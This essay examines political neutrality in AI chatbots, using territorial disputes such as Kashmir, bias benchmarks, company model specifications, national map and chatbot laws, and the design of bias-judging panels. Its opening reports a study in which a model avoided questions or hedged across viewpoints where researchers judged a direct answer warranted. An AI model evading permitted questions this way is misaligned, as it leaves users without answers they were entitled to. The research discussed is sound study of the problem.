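Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, tested whether models give direct answers when they should. They wrote 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and decided that a model should answer them directly. GPT-4o did so 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 69% of its answers and avoided the question in another 17%. Some of that caution was reasonable, since the declaration includes a right to paid holidays, which people can sensibly debate. GPT-4o also classified the answers,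 including its own, and in a small check, people agreed with only 75% of its labels.

Tests can reward false balance. Salnikov and colleagues let models call two countries' accounts of an event "equally correct". Llama 4 Maverick did this for more than half of the events in four of the six pairs of countries, and the researchers describe its choices as neutral. But "equally correct" is also a judgement, and it's mistaken if one of the accounts has the facts wrong. Qwen2.5 called the British and American accounts equally correct 9% of the time when the accounts were unlabelled and 73% when the prompt named the countries. The accounts were the same in both cases, so the increase came from the names and not from the evidence.

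### Whether leaning to one side is bias

If one side makes more false claims than the other, an accurate model will agree with that side less. The models' lean towards Ukraine in Chupilkin's test could therefore come from bias, from better evidence on Ukraine's side, or from both.

Suppose a similar test has ten pairs of statements, and the evidence clearly favours country A in four of them. A fair model might give A's statements 90 points and B's 10 in those four pairs, and give both sides 50 in the other six. Its average balance would be 32 points in A's favour. A model that scored 0 would either be rating A's statements lower than the evidence supports in the first four pairs or be offsetting them by favouring B in the other six.

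The choice of midpoint can reverse the direction of a bias. In March 2022, the UN General Assembly voted by 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. If abstentions count as 0, that vote comes to about −75 on Chupilkin's scale, where −100 is the most pro-Ukrainian score. The models' average across countries was about −48, which favours Ukraine relative to zero but Russia relative to the vote. This comparison is only illustrative, because the vote and the statements cover different things.

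A company could excuse any slant by claiming that the evidence supports it. To prevent this, researchers could decide which statements are factual before they run the test, publish their reasons, and report the factual and value questions separately. They should also check whether answers differ between languages, because stronger evidence for one side can't justify such a difference. The models leaned further towards Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian than in Russian, although the strength of Ukraine's case doesn't depend on the language of the question.

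### Pluralism and approximate neutrality

Many proposals aim to accommodate several views instead of finding one neutral answer. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways to do this, and Fisher and colleagues draw on their work.

A model with "Overton pluralism" presents the range of reasonable views in one answer. On Kashmir, it would cover the cases for India, for Pakistan and for independence. Fisher and colleagues consider this fair and informative but warn that answers can become long and that people will argue over which views are reasonable. The choice of sides can also leave out the people most affected. Salnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their material on the Korean War lacks Korean perspectives, and a test that compares only India's and Pakistan's claims would leave out Kashmiris.

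A "steerable" model adapts to a perspective that the user states. If a student in Lahore asks for Pakistan's best arguments for a school debate, the model supplies them. The danger is that a model may also adapt without being asked. Someone who mentions living in Lahore may want to know what Indians think, and would learn little from a model that gave only Pakistani views. Fisher and colleagues call this mirroring "reflective neutrality" and warn that it can reinforce what users already believe.

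A model with "distributional pluralism" gives each answer as often as people in some population would, so the result depends on which population is chosen. India has about 1.45 billion people and Pakistan about 250 million. If everyone supported their own country's claim to the disputed region, a model that matched the two populations combined would give India's answer 85% of the time. The roughly 20 million people who live in the region would make up little more than 1% of the total. An individual user would get one side's answer at random.

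Fisher and colleagues argue that none of these methods can make a model fully neutral. A moderate position is still a position, and even the case for neutrality rests on values such as tolerance. Silence tends to favour whoever is already stronger, so it doesn't solve the problem. Nobody can fully check whether a model is neutral, because the effects of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden. A model's answers also vary at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a biased answer.

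These arguments show that a developer can't satisfy everybody, but some answers can still be less biased than others. Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree. As a possible exception, they mention that people who already share a value such as tolerance may be able to agree on neutral reasons for a rule. They recommend approximating neutrality and describe eight ways to do so, including refusing to answer, labelling an answer's bias, and letting people choose among many models with different views.

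Some of the eight definitions of an unbiased answer conflict. Treating all users alike rules out mirroring each user's views, so a developer has to choose between them. For a question about a border, treating users alike seems the better default, since a user who wants one side's case can ask for it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, treats factual and moral questions differently. The model should rely on evidence from reliable sources for factual questions. On moral questions, it should generally give relevant context, including laws and cultural perspectives, without taking a stance. It should, however, clearly say that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, are wrong. It should also avoid "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists.

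When a subject has several sides, the model should present the strongest arguments for each and give them space in proportion to their "level of acceptance and evidential support". These two measures can conflict, since almost everyone in a country may accept a claim that has little evidence behind it. The phrase also doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. The question of whom Kashmir belongs to is partly factual and partly moral, so two careful readers could apply different rules to it.

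In the document, OpenAI calls refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda" and gives a refusal to describe the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre as an example of what a model should not do. OpenAI has since revised the document, and its *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 version that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for questions such as "Why did Kashmir vote to join India?"

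Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude offers balanced perspectives on controversial topics by default, but operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can turn this off, for example in a service for practising debates. OpenAI's rules allow something similar. In one of their examples, a business tells the model to argue against affirmative action, and the user may not know about the instruction. But in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits to never using its own hidden instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. How much a user can rely on balance therefore depends on the product as well as the model.

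Written rules describe how a company intends its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow its rules. In 2026, Anthropic measured its own models for even-handedness and gave Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a score of 96%. These scores provide little evidence of how the models handle questions about Kashmir.

### Maps and laws that demand different answers

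Map-makers have dealt with this problem for much longer. Google Maps shows users in India a solid border around all of Kashmir, while most users elsewhere see dashed lines that mark a dispute. Showing each country its own map keeps Google within the law, but an Indian and a Pakistani who look up Kashmir may never realise that they are seeing different borders. Natural Earth, the free map data that Chupilkin used, by default draws borders according to who controls the territory, but it also offers versions that follow particular countries' views.

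Governments' demands can be impossible to reconcile. Under an Indian law of 1961, later amended to cover maps, publishing a map of India that differs from the official one can lead to six months in prison. India's official map includes Aksai Chin, but Chinese law requires published maps to follow China's official map, which puts Aksai Chin in China.

China also regulates chatbots directly. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public there have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that undermines national unity. A chatbot that described Taiwan's status as disputed would probably break these rules.

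President Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Companies can still offer other models to the public. The order lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological "dogma", which is itself a judgement about which views are ideological. A model trained to call Taiwan part of China in every answer would be hard to sell to US agencies, and a model that met the order's standard might be illegal to offer in China.

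Political pressure can also influence which biases companies measure. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic publicised Claude's even-handedness as the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic had been testing for political bias since February of that year, before the administration issued its order on "woke AI", so the order can't be the only reason Anthropic measures this bias.

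A company that operates in several countries could apply each country's law only within that country and tell users when a law has changed an answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* allows adaptation to local law and commits the company to being open about significant changes, especially those that affect human rights. A sentence such as "Indian law restricts how this service describes the border" would at least show the user that other descriptions exist. Such a notice may not always be possible, since a government that bans an answer may also ban any mention of the ban.

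### Judging answers when people keep disagreeing

In an experiment published in 1985 by the psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students watched the same television reports about a massacre in Beirut, and each group thought the reports were biased against its own side. If people react to chatbots in the same way, neither complaints from both sides nor a lack of complaints from one side proves that an answer is fair.

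Results from American politics are more encouraging. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge models' answers to political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats tended to see a left-wing slant, and they saw less of it when the researchers had told the models to be neutral. People who disagree about politics can therefore partly agree on which answers are slanted. This may be easier for Americans, who share a country and its news, than for Indians and Pakistanis. An answer that seems less slanted also isn't necessarily more accurate.

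A panel with judges from each side could test answers about a territorial dispute for bias. For Kashmir, it would need Indians, Pakistanis and people from the different parts of Kashmir itself. It would be better to ask the judges whether an answer describes their side's view in terms they would accept than to ask which answer they prefer, because their preferences would mostly reflect their nationality. eWeek's article *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic trains Claude to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which has the same goal.

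The way a developer combines the judgements also matters. Suppose 90% of Indian judges and 30% of Pakistani judges accept one answer, while 55% of Indian judges and 50% of Pakistani judges accept another. The first answer has the higher average, 60% compared with 52.5%, but most Pakistani judges reject it. If the developer instead ranks answers by their score in the least satisfied group, the second answer wins. This method gives every group something close to a veto, which a group could use to block a true statement it dislikes. Judges should therefore decide whether an answer represents their views fairly, but its facts should be checked against evidence.

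Choosing the judges is also political. Judges who speak English and work online may hold different views from their neighbours, and a judge in Srinagar or Xinjiang may be afraid to answer honestly. Companies have only begun to ask the public about such questions. In 2025, OpenAI described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and its proposed rules. It acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

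Panels are more useful if the developer has already published a standard. In explaining its own standard, OpenAI argues that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or intended. If a company states that it describes borders by who controls the territory and then mentions the main claims, a Pakistani user can check whether an answer follows that rule and can also object to the rule. Without a published rule, a complaint that an answer is a mistake looks the same as a complaint about the company's policy.

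Researchers can also report results under several standards. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that breaks a model's biases down by type, with separate labels for different countries and languages. A label for territorial disputes could show how often answers match control on the ground, how often they match UN resolutions, and what share of the least satisfied group accepts them. Researchers can score the same responses under each standard, so most of the extra work would be adding reference answers. A company could still advertise only its most flattering figure, so whoever runs the test should fix the list of standards beforehand and include every result on the label.
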